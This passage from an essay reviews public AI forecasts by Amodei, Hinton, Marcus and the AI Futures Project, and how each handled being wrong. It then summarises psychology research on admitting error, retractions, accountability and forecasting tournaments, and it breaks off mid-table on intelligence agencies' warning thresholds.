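Amodei made his forecast in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, while answering a question about what AI would do to people's working lives. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said of it, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. The window for the 90% forecast closed in September 2025. None of his later statements covered programming as a whole:

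| When | What Amodei said | Code he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 90% in "three to six months" | Programming, with no company named |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Anthropic's |
| October 2025 | "Absolutely true", then, when the interviewer pressed him, "on many teams" | That of Anthropic and some companies it works with, then of many teams at Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | "That happened, at least at some places" | That of Anthropic and many users of its models |

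Read strictly as a claim about all programming, the forecast failed. In January 2026, four months after the window closed, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses other than Anthropic. The magazine also misstated the forecast as "six to nine months" and "up to 90%", which added three months to the deadline and a hedge, "up to", that Amodei hadn't used.

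On the generous reading, the forecast covers only Anthropic's own code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research a little over seven months after the forecast, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The share would have been closer to 90% if it had included all useful code, such as scripts that someone ran once. Part of this evidence came from private conversations, and Anthropic had published no precise figure. But Amodei's range of 70% to 90% in September also suggests that the company as a whole had not clearly reached 90%. So the forecast probably missed its deadline even on the generous reading.

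The forecast probably didn't miss by much, however. Redwood Research expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's code nine to fifteen months after the forecast (between December 2025 and June 2026). In late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, though he didn't say how he had counted (Fortune, 2026).

So "right but off on timing" would have been a good defence of the generous reading, but Amodei didn't use it. In October 2025 he could have said that Anthropic was at about half and needed a few more months, and Cherny's figure would have supported him three months later. Redwood Research was more worried by his failure to admit he had been wrong than by the forecast's optimism. It also wanted to praise chief executives for making checkable short-term predictions, because criticism like its own might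 discourage them from making any.

The three tests give different results for the two parts of Amodei's defence. He told Patel that people had misunderstood him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He is right about that, because in the same answer in March 2025 he had said that programmers would still have to specify what to build and make the design decisions. But he did not say beforehand that his forecast was limited to particular companies. He probably would not accept such a limit from a sceptic who had predicted that AI would write less than half of all code and then pointed to one slow-moving bank. The limit also rules out almost nothing, because a single small start-up would satisfy "at least at some places".

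The objection that a forecast can be self-fulfilling applies here too. Amodei runs the company whose code he now points to, and Redwood Research notes that staff who use AI as much as possible, to learn its abilities and test their own product, would raise the share of code written by AI. If the forecast came true at Anthropic, that is weaker evidence of foresight than if it had come true across the industry. These objections don't affect his twelve-month forecast, because he said only that it "may" happen.

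### "Stop training radiologists"

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". His reason, as quoted in The New Republic, was that it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better than" radiologists. Most retellings leave out that he also allowed a longer limit, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives as ten years at most.

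Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The usual evidence against Hinton bears mainly on the advice. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the profession's average salary in 2025 at $571,000. These figures show that hospitals still want radiologists, but that could be true even if software read every scan better than they did, because radiologists do much more than read scans.

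In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis but hadn't made that clear, and that he had been wrong on timing but not direction. He now expected AI and people together to interpret most medical images.

On a strict reading, Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists at their job by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest, and AI missed both deadlines. Even on the more generous reading that he meant only image analysis, AI missed the 2021 deadline by his own account. Whether it met the 2026 deadline is harder to judge, because AI is good at finding particular abnormalities, such as a lung lesion, and Hinton never said which images would count or how to compare AI with radiologists.

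The narrower reading, that Hinton meant AI would take over only one part of radiologists' work, is plausible, since in 2016 the excitement about deep learning came largely from its success with images. But it undermines his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals would still need them for the rest of the work.

Hinton's advice turned out not to be useful, because demand for radiologists went up, but its timing had some merit. A doctor writing in *The New Republic* was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton spoke and still in the second year of hospital training in October 2024. Anyone choosing radiology in 2016 had to consider the job market of the late 2020s and beyond, so a forecast that was a few years early could still have been useful to them.

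"Wrong on timing but not direction" also fails the last test on its own, since it rules out only a world in which AI gets no better at reading scans. Hinton's new forecast does better because it rules out machines reading most scans alone, which is roughly what he had expected in 2016. He also conceded that his earlier claim was too broad and its date was wrong, whereas Amodei had called his own forecast true.

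### "Pure fantasy"

Sceptics also get things wrong, and their mistakes can be harder to identify because they often dismiss someone else's forecast without making their own. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Todd describes the forecast as being about AI's success in mathematics, but quotes only those two words from Marcus.

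The likely target is a podcast released on 17 July 2025. According to the notes in *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same conversation he thought it reasonable to predict "specialized AI savants in every field within five years".

On 19 July 2026, a year and two days after the podcast, an AI model settled a problem that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had survived checking by the next morning. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium problem in September and hundreds of other open problems by October. All of this happened within Schmidt's two years.

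If Marcus was dismissing the forecast about mathematics, he was badly wrong. He gave no probability, but "pure fantasy" can hardly mean more than about 1%, which would give him a Brier score of 0.98. A generous reader could say that Schmidt's event was vague as well. World-class mathematicians choose which questions are worth asking and build theories as well as proving things, and nobody had agreed on a rule for deciding when a machine qualified. Marcus may also have been thinking of the forecast of savants in every field, which runs until July 2030. Even then he overclaimed, because that forecast came true in mathematics within a year.

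Marcus has since acknowledged some of the results. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) called the work "clearly impressive". On X, he wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on easily verified mathematics carries over to everything else. After OpenAI's large release of results in October, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) said that the new system could be a real step toward AGI or clever engineering in a "verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate.

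That complaint is reasonable, and a strong result in mathematics doesn't settle what AI can do in other fields. But Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians didn't depend on that. Saying that the success may not spread changes the subject from whether AI would do this to what it means now that it has. The October remark also rules out nothing as a forecast, because it allows for the success spreading or not spreading.

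Marcus has criticised a rival for doing something similar. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, objected that Musk had "quietly" pushed back the date. By that standard, a critic who first says "AI won't do this" and later says "AI has done only this" should mention the earlier remark.

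Marcus publishes dated predictions and returns to them, which few people on either side of the debate do. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged his seven core predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about an OpenAI model that had been announced but not released. He was marking his own work, but readers could see the predictions and disagree.

Marcus's best defence on mathematics is also something he wrote down beforehand. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, listed tasks by which to judge AI at the end of 2027 (Marcus and Brundage 2024). The list included persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries produced with little or no human involvement. It shows that Marcus cared about breadth before the mathematical results arrived. But it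 also included turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, so he had not set mathematics aside as the easy part. If AI still can't do most of the other tasks when 2027 ends, Marcus will have good evidence that its success in mathematics didn't spread, provided that he and Brundage can agree on what counts as Pulitzer calibre.

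## What admitting error costs and earns

Hinton admitted that he had overstated his claim about radiologists, while Amodei insisted that his forecast about code had come true. Forecasters have to guess how people will react to either response. Psychologists have studied these reactions mostly in cases where a scientist's finding failed when another laboratory repeated the experiment. Such cases resemble missed forecasts fairly well, because someone has made a public claim and the evidence has gone against it.

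### What scientists fear

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, recruited 281 published scientists, mostly through psychologists' online networks. Each imagined that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. About half imagined a finding of their own that they were proud of, and the rest imagined somebody else's. In the scenario, the scientist behind the finding then wrote online either that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that the effect was still real. Participants answered 15 questions about that scientist's reputation, and their answers were averaged into a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

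| Whose finding failed | The scientist admits being wrong | The scientist stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Somebody else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Participants expected others to judge them more harshly than they judged others. They thought better of a colleague who admitted the mistake, but didn't expect admitting it to help them much. On questions about suspicion of the scientist's other work, they expected admission to hurt them slightly, though it slightly improved their opinion of a colleague. Admission affected expectations and judgments significantly differently only on those questions, so the evidence that scientists misjudge admission in particular is weak.

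The comparison is also imperfect because participants who imagined their own failure guessed what "other scientists would" think, while the others reported what "I would" think. Some of the gap may come from people overrating their own fairness.

### Owning up, dismissing and moving on

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults a similar question. Respondents rated a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then rated X again after various later events. The table shows how far the ratings moved, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a medium one.

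| What happened next | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Researchers who published a failure to replicate their own result gained about as much in perceived ability as those whose result was confirmed, and more in perceived ethics. When another researcher failed to replicate the result, the original researcher's ratings fell slightly to moderately, and fell most if they criticised the attempt. Their ratings rose if they agreed that the original result might be wrong. The article *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites findings of this kind as a sign that scientists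 may be right to worry about failed replications.

Moving on without checking received the worst ratings. Many public forecasters do this when they make a prediction, let the date pass and make another.

Ebersole and colleagues also surveyed 313 psychology researchers, who answered much as the public did but were more forgiving of scientists who moved on. The researchers preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, but thought the second was more likely to get and keep a job. So admitting error may earn a researcher respect without helping their career. Similarly, a forecaster who admits error could easily win peers' admiration for candour while invitations go to someone with a better story.

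In two studies with 702 participants, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021, *No harm in being self-corrective*) found that the public rated self-critical researchers as more trustworthy. In the second study, most of the difference came from low ratings for researchers who offered no self-criticism. If that is right, admitting a mistake mainly prevents a loss of trust and earns little extra.

Scientists who have corrected real papers report a more mixed experience. In *Opening the black box of article retractions*, some describe helpful journals and supportive colleagues. Others say their peers called them self-saboteurs, and one respondent now teaches students never to admit errors. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, psychologists described findings of their own that they no longer believed. The project's paper, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, adds that another reason for silence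 is that correcting old work takes time from new work, which counts for more.

### What retractions cost

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied real scientists, rather than the imaginary people in surveys, after a journal withdrew one of their papers. It followed citations to 1,737 authors' earlier papers, about 26 per author, none of which had been withdrawn. It compared each paper with others from the same field and year that had a very similar citation history.

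The withdrawn paper lost more than 80% of its yearly citations whether or not its authors had reported the error. When somebody else had reported it, the authors' earlier papers were losing 12.5% of their citations five or more years later. When the authors had reported it themselves, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss, and the best estimate of the loss after five years was about zero.

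Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent. People who invent data seldom report themselves, and authors reported only about a fifth of the retractions. Part of the difference is therefore probably a penalty for worse conduct, unrelated to candour.

Taken at face value, the figures show when confession pays. Suppose an author has found an error in a paper and cares only about citations. A retraction costs the paper 2.88 citations a year on average. If someone else exposes the error, the author's earlier papers together lose another 2.36. If *q* is the chance that somebody else will find it:

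cost of confessing = 2.88

expected cost of silence = *q* × (2.88 + 2.36)

Confessing is cheaper if *q* is above about 55%. The threshold is higher if self-reported errors escape punishment partly because they are milder.

A forecaster's *q* depends largely on how they worded the forecast. Someone who said that AI would transform medicine "soon" has a *q* of nearly zero, so staying silent carries almost no risk. A forecaster who published an event, a date and a probability is much more likely to be exposed, and so has less to lose by admitting the error first. We should therefore expect most public admissions to come from people who made precise forecasts, but this would not show that precise forecasters are wrong more often.

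### When the correction is the bad news

Health officials publicly revised their advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, reminded 1,399 Americans of official guidance on subjects such as masks, stressing to some that the advice had changed and to others that it had stayed the same. On a seven-point scale, stressing change rather than consistency lowered ratings of officials' expertise from 5.30 to 4.91 and of their trustworthiness from 5.17 to 4.80.

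Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey had found something similar in April 2020, when they showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of COVID-19 deaths. The participants they also reminded that President Trump had earlier played down the virus trusted the government less and were less likely to revise their own estimates in response to the projection. It is hard to tell whether these participants were reacting to the inconsistency or to the original error, since some may simply have thought that Trump had been badly wrong.

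These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that admission helps, because the studies made different comparisons. Respondents in the replication surveys already knew that a result was in doubt, and compared a scientist who admitted it with one who didn't. Participants in the pandemic experiments compared officials who had changed their advice with officials who apparently never needed to. People prefer someone who was right all along, but a forecaster who has already been wrong can only choose whether to admit it.

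Peers and the public may judge admitted errors differently largely because they learn of them differently. Peers have often already heard about a mistake from whoever found it, so they have only the author's response left to judge. Members of the public often first learn of a mistake from the correction. They may also have acted on the original advice, and few of them want to know how the experts reasoned. I doubt that the public is harsher by temperament, because its ratings of Researcher X closely matched those of researchers.

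AI forecasters have to face both audiences with the same announcement.

### A $500 bounty

The AI Futures Project offers bounties to people who find mistakes in its work. In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a very long critique of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder".

One objection concerned a curve that the model used in some of its simulations. It started with AI that could handle coding tasks of 15 minutes and doubled that length in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Those times have a finite sum:

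4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, so by then the curve reaches tasks of any length, even if AI starts out able to do only a nanosecond of work. The 10% largely determined the answer, yet the original version treated it as certain. The critic also showed that a graph the group had posted on social media didn't represent the model well, and that one of its arguments for accelerating progress supported the opposite conclusion.

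Lifland, replying on behalf of Kokotajlo as well, conceded the points about the graph and the argument, apologised for changing the forecast on the website without announcing it, and paid the critic $500. Lifland maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and that the model was the least bad one available, but later added that changes prompted by the critique might move their median significantly.

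The critic had praised the group's openness while calling the model pretty bad, but one reader found the group's reply unsatisfying and suspected it of picking numbers to match its intuitions. Lifland replied that the group should perhaps have included a prominent warning that the model relied on guessed inputs, but hesitated to add one because outsiders might then dismiss the model as useless. Lifland admitted that this hesitation could be motivated reasoning. Scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence Project faced the same risk, that a correction to one part of a study would discredit the rest.

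People who offer a bounty deliberately raise *q*, the chance that someone else finds the error, which is a good sign about them. But $500 is little for so much work, and the group decides what counts as a mistake. It paid for the errors it conceded, but the dispute over the model's structure continued.

### "Less than 4%"

In November 2026 the group reported a bigger miss. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

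One surprise can't prove a model wrong, but it should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 80% sure a model is sound. The model gives an event a 4% chance, and the person thinks the chance is 40% if the model isn't sound. If the event happens, the person should be only about 29% sure that the model is sound.

Lifland and colleagues say plainly that the model was wrong. They looked for the cause in both its inputs and its structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The size of the error also depends on the total speed-up, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, AI can't be responsible for a factor of 1.7, and the model did much better than Lifland and colleagues now think.

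The forecasters also kept using the model, but only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a legitimate way to learn from evidence if the model's structure is sound, but otherwise the few remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. The filtered model gave a median date of February 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. Their simpler extrapolations, which matter more here because they don't all depend on the model, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

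Lifland and colleagues asked readers to correct any mistakes, but said that errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The group had responded to its critic in the same way in 2025, conceding details and defending the conclusion. It may have been right both times, but it gave up less by conceding errors than it might seem.

### A hypothesis: admission is cheaper when it helps the speaker's cause

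The AI Futures Project wants companies and governments to slow AI development down. Its case becomes more urgent if its forecast dates were too late and weaker if they were too early. Audiences plausibly punish a correction less when it strengthens the speaker's cause, but only a few cases so far bear on this.

When the group moved its dates later between November 2025 and January 2026, some of the press treated the move as a retreat. When it moved them earlier in April 2026, the first commenter on its post thanked it for important work, though people who comment on a group's own blog are mostly its supporters. After the larger move in November, Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continues, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline presents the admission of error as a reason to believe the new date. Nextgov/FCW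 ran a story under the same quotation that month and reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Todd had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Many readers accused Todd of falling for company hype in a March 2025 article on AGI. Nineteen months later, Todd admitted that the article had underestimated progress, which was also a reply to those readers.

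Other explanations fit these cases about as well. Editors like alarming news, so they may welcome any move toward an earlier date, whoever makes it. The November revision rested on an outside body's estimate, and other forecasters were moving the same way, which makes an error look less personal. Defense One also writes for people who follow security professionally, unlike the newspapers that covered the delay. The pandemic experiments count against a strong version of the hypothesis. The revisions in Gretton and colleagues' study mostly went from lower risk to higher, which supported the officials' case for caution, but the officials' ratings still fell. Nobody in that study saw a revision toward lower risk, so ratings might have fallen further after one.

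An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show readers a forecaster who moves a median forecast by three years, randomly varying the direction and whether the forecaster advocates a slowdown or is a sceptic. If people just like alarming news, they should judge both forecasters more favourably for moving earlier than for moving later. If the speaker's cause matters, they should judge the sceptic more harshly for moving earlier and the advocate more harshly for moving later.

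If the hypothesis holds, these admissions also deserve different amounts of credit. Researcher X gained respect by giving up a result that X would have liked to keep. The closest equivalent in the AI Futures Project's record is its announcement that progress looked slower than in its scenario, which gave opponents an argument against the group. That announcement is better evidence of the group's honesty than the November admission.

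### Why a schedule may help

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues said they tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. Nobody has tested whether a schedule makes it easier for AI forecasters to correct themselves, but there are reasons to expect that it does.

A forecaster's publishing schedule affects what readers infer from a new announcement. Suppose a forecaster's view shifts substantially in one quarter out of five. If the forecaster publishes only then, every announcement reports an error. If the forecaster posts every quarter, four out of five posts report little change, and readers who see a new one have no reason to assume that anything has gone wrong.

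With a schedule, people also know in advance that changes are coming. In the pandemic study, some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that officials who follow the best evidence will have to change their advice as the evidence changes. The table shows how they rated officials' expertise afterwards.

| | Reminded that advice stayed the same | Reminded that advice changed |
|---|---|---|
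| No forewarning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Forewarning | 5.01 | 5.09 |

The warning removed the penalty for changing, but it also lowered ratings for officials who hadn't changed anything. A forecaster who promises revisions and then makes none might look worse. Gretton and colleagues also note that the warning came from researchers, and that people might treat the same words from officials as an excuse. A schedule announced well in advance should raise that suspicion somewhat less than an explanation given with the correction.

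Regular updates also let outsiders check for bias. A forecaster who reasons well can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they think next quarter's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, today's should already be 40%. This rule is exact for probabilities but only approximate for median years. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly or had a reason to start too high or too low. Kokotajlo's median has moved both ways, which is mildly reassuring, though there are too few revisions to conclude much.

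Finally, a fixed date limits the forecaster's freedom to rush out convenient corrections and delay awkward ones. The November 2026 update shows how easily forecasters can regain that freedom. The group published it quickly, citing the urgency of the topic, soon after METR released an estimate that supported its case for a pause. But Kokotajlo had also volunteered the unwelcome news in November 2025, several weeks before the group released the new model that put numbers on the delay.

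## What experiments on accountability found

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. A forecaster who promises quarterly updates is accountable in this sense, because they expect readers to ask for reasons. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Philip Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't lead to better judgments.

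Accountability makes people think more self-critically only when they learn, before taking a position, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. It helps if the audience seems well informed and interested in accuracy. If people think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views more forcefully or stop trying.

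Each condition removes an easier option. People who know what the audience thinks can agree with it, and people who have already taken a stand can put their effort into defending it. Without those options, the best way to prepare is to anticipate a reasonable critic's objections.

### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied accountability in 325 University of California students. The students gave their opinions on racial quotas, tuition at the university, a US-Soviet nuclear freeze and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously and believed that researchers at another institution would analyse the answers. The others expected to justify their opinions to another student in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about that student's views, some expected a consistent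 liberal, and some expected a consistent conservative.

Half the students wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A student who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between horror at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3, and one who also worked out when the penalty would be justified scored 5. The attitude scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, and higher means more liberal.

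| Whom the students expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Students who wrote down their thoughts first produced the most complex ones when they didn't know their audience's views. When they did know, they shifted their own attitudes toward those views. The attitudes of students expecting a liberal audience and those expecting a conservative one differed by more than a point, although they were assigned at random.

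The students who rated the policies first didn't shift significantly toward their audience's views. Flattering a partner wouldn't have required five minutes' thought, so Tetlock and colleagues suspected that the other students had imagined the coming conversation and partly persuaded themselves. A forecaster whose estimate moves toward an audience's view may therefore believe the new estimate.

Taking a position simplified the students' thinking only if somebody was going to question them. The unknown audience had raised complexity to 2.05 among students who thought before giving their ratings, but it lowered complexity to 1.39 among those who had already given them. Students in the second group mostly listed reasons why they were right.

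These differences are modest. Even the best group averaged below 3, the score a student earned for seeing two sides of an issue. The experiment also measured how people reasoned, not whether they were right, because the death penalty question has no correct answer.

### More thought, but not always better judgment

An earlier experiment did measure accuracy. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Before seeing any evidence about the test-takers, some learned that they would have to justify their predictions. They predicted more accurately, with confidence that better matched their accuracy, than people who learned this only afterwards or who never had to justify anything.

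But thinking harder can also make a prediction worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict Robert's college grades. When people know that Robert studied 31 hours a week, they predict high grades. If they also learn that he plays tennis and describes himself as cheerful, they predict grades closer to the average, although these facts are irrelevant to his grades. Students who expected to justify their predictions made this mistake more than the others, but they also made more use of additional facts that were relevant. Accountability made them use more information without making them better at telling which information mattered. Similarly, an AI forecaster with one good indicator might weaken a forecast by adding ten poor ones to look thorough.

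Known audiences also influence people at work. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies evaluated an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

An audience can judge forecasters on how they reasoned (process accountability) or on whether they were right (outcome accountability). One argument for judging the process is that bad luck can make a well-founded forecast miss. Judging results can also encourage people to follow the crowd, because an employer can't fire everyone, and to manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose every year. The managers kept earnings rising by changing when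 they shipped goods and by paying early for services, which cost the company money. A forecaster could also improve an average score by choosing easy questions.

Process accountability also gives people some idea of what to do. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared demanding good outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who had to explain their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. They also found that these people took more irrelevant information into account, much as Robert's judges did.

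The case for judging outcomes is that procedures can turn into rituals. An employee who follows every guideline has an excuse for any failure, and may put more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the world. Judging outcomes leaves people free to find methods that the guidelines don't mention. It also protects dissenters, because colleagues can't easily dismiss an unpopular analyst as careless if the analyst has a long record of being right.

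Whether process or outcome accountability works better may depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgments when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. The advantage disappeared when the clues interacted. AI forecasting has many such interactions. More chips, for example, help a company train AI only if it has the electricity to run them. De Langhe and colleagues don't claim that outcome accountability improved performance when clues interacted, although Patil and colleagues cite them as showing this.

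Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found even less effect. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In 20 of 250 practice rounds, one group had to explain an estimate well enough for somebody else to reproduce it. Explaining did not change accuracy in this experiment or in a second one with a simpler rule. It only made people less confident in the rounds where they had to do it. Everyone in the first experiment also earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after every practice round, so explaining may have had little left to improve.

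Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory experiments tested outcome accountability fairly. In most of them, the people judged on process didn't know what their judges considered a good process, so they had to think about what anybody might find reasonable. Real organisations usually have a rulebook, which people can follow without thinking. The experimenters also tended to promise participants judged on process an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel valued, while some of those judged on outcomes got only a bonus.

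### Ten months of forecasts

Tetlock's research team tested both kinds of accountability over a longer period during the tournaments that identified the superforecasters. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, which they could change until the question closed, and could write down their reasons.

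The researchers first gave everyone in the main experiment 90 minutes of training. It taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened, to update their forecasts and to review their mistakes. They then randomly assigned people to one of three systems:

- **Outcome.** Forecasters received Brier scores as questions resolved, about three times a month, and a ranking for accuracy. They could use the training or ignore it.
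- **Process.** Forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it came from activities that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, though forecasters didn't know exactly which activities counted. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were.
- **Hybrid.** Forecasters received both scores, with equal weight.

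The researchers averaged each group's probabilities on each question and scored the average. The table uses Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which lower scores are better.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| No accountability | 0.41 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Outcome | 0.28 |

The largest gap, between no accountability and outcome accountability, is the least trustworthy because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the group without accountability. They recruited that group separately, largely through media coverage of the tournament, set fewer entry requirements and put it on a different platform. Its members also got no training or feedback, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes. Among forecasters judged on outcomes, those with and without training scored 0.28 and 0.27, which suggests that training didn't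 cause the gap, though the separate recruitment and missing feedback could have.

The comparison between the other three groups is sounder. When the researchers scored each group's average forecast, the group judged on process did significantly worse than the groups judged on outcomes or on both. The gap was smaller when forecasters were scored individually, and it disappeared when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the Brier score. Individuals judged on outcomes did about as well as those judged on both.

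Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. This fits the researchers' expectation that people would need time to learn from results. Forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in every group, so bad guidelines do not explain the process group's lower accuracy. But the outcome group also received accuracy scores throughout the season, while the process group saw only how questions had turned out during the season and got its scores at the end. Part of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback rather than from being judged on results.

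The process group was better at sharing what it knew. The researchers removed names and probabilities from the written explanations and showed them to the outside raters, who could then change their own forecasts. Raters changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of the changes improved accuracy, whichever group had written the explanation, and the improvements were no larger for the process group's explanations than for the others. A thousand readings of process-group explanations would therefore produce about 90 improved forecasts, compared with about 70 for the outcome group.

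An organisation that wants its members to learn from each other may therefore prefer the hybrid system, which nearly matched outcome accountability on accuracy and process accountability on persuasion. The researchers tried only an equal split between the two scores, so the best balance is unknown.

### Accountability ping-pong

Both systems in the tournament applied the same rules all year, but the standards behind public blame usually change. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the warning signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for seeing weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that didn't exist. An agency that has missed a threat starts giving warnings on less evidence. It then gets a reputation for false alarms and demands more evidence again, until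 it misses another threat. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle accountability ping-pong.

Changing the threshold doesn't make the agency any better at telling real threats from harmless ones. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agency looks at 100 suspicious cases, of which 10 are real threats, and the evidence in both kinds of case is assumed to follow a bell curve. Real threats look more alarming on average, but some harmless cases look alarming too.

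| The agency | Real threats it warns about, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| After criticism for a false alarm, warns only on strong evidence | 6 | 10 |
| After criticism for a miss, warns on weak evidence too | 9 | 36 |
| Gets better at reading the evidence | 9 | 10 |

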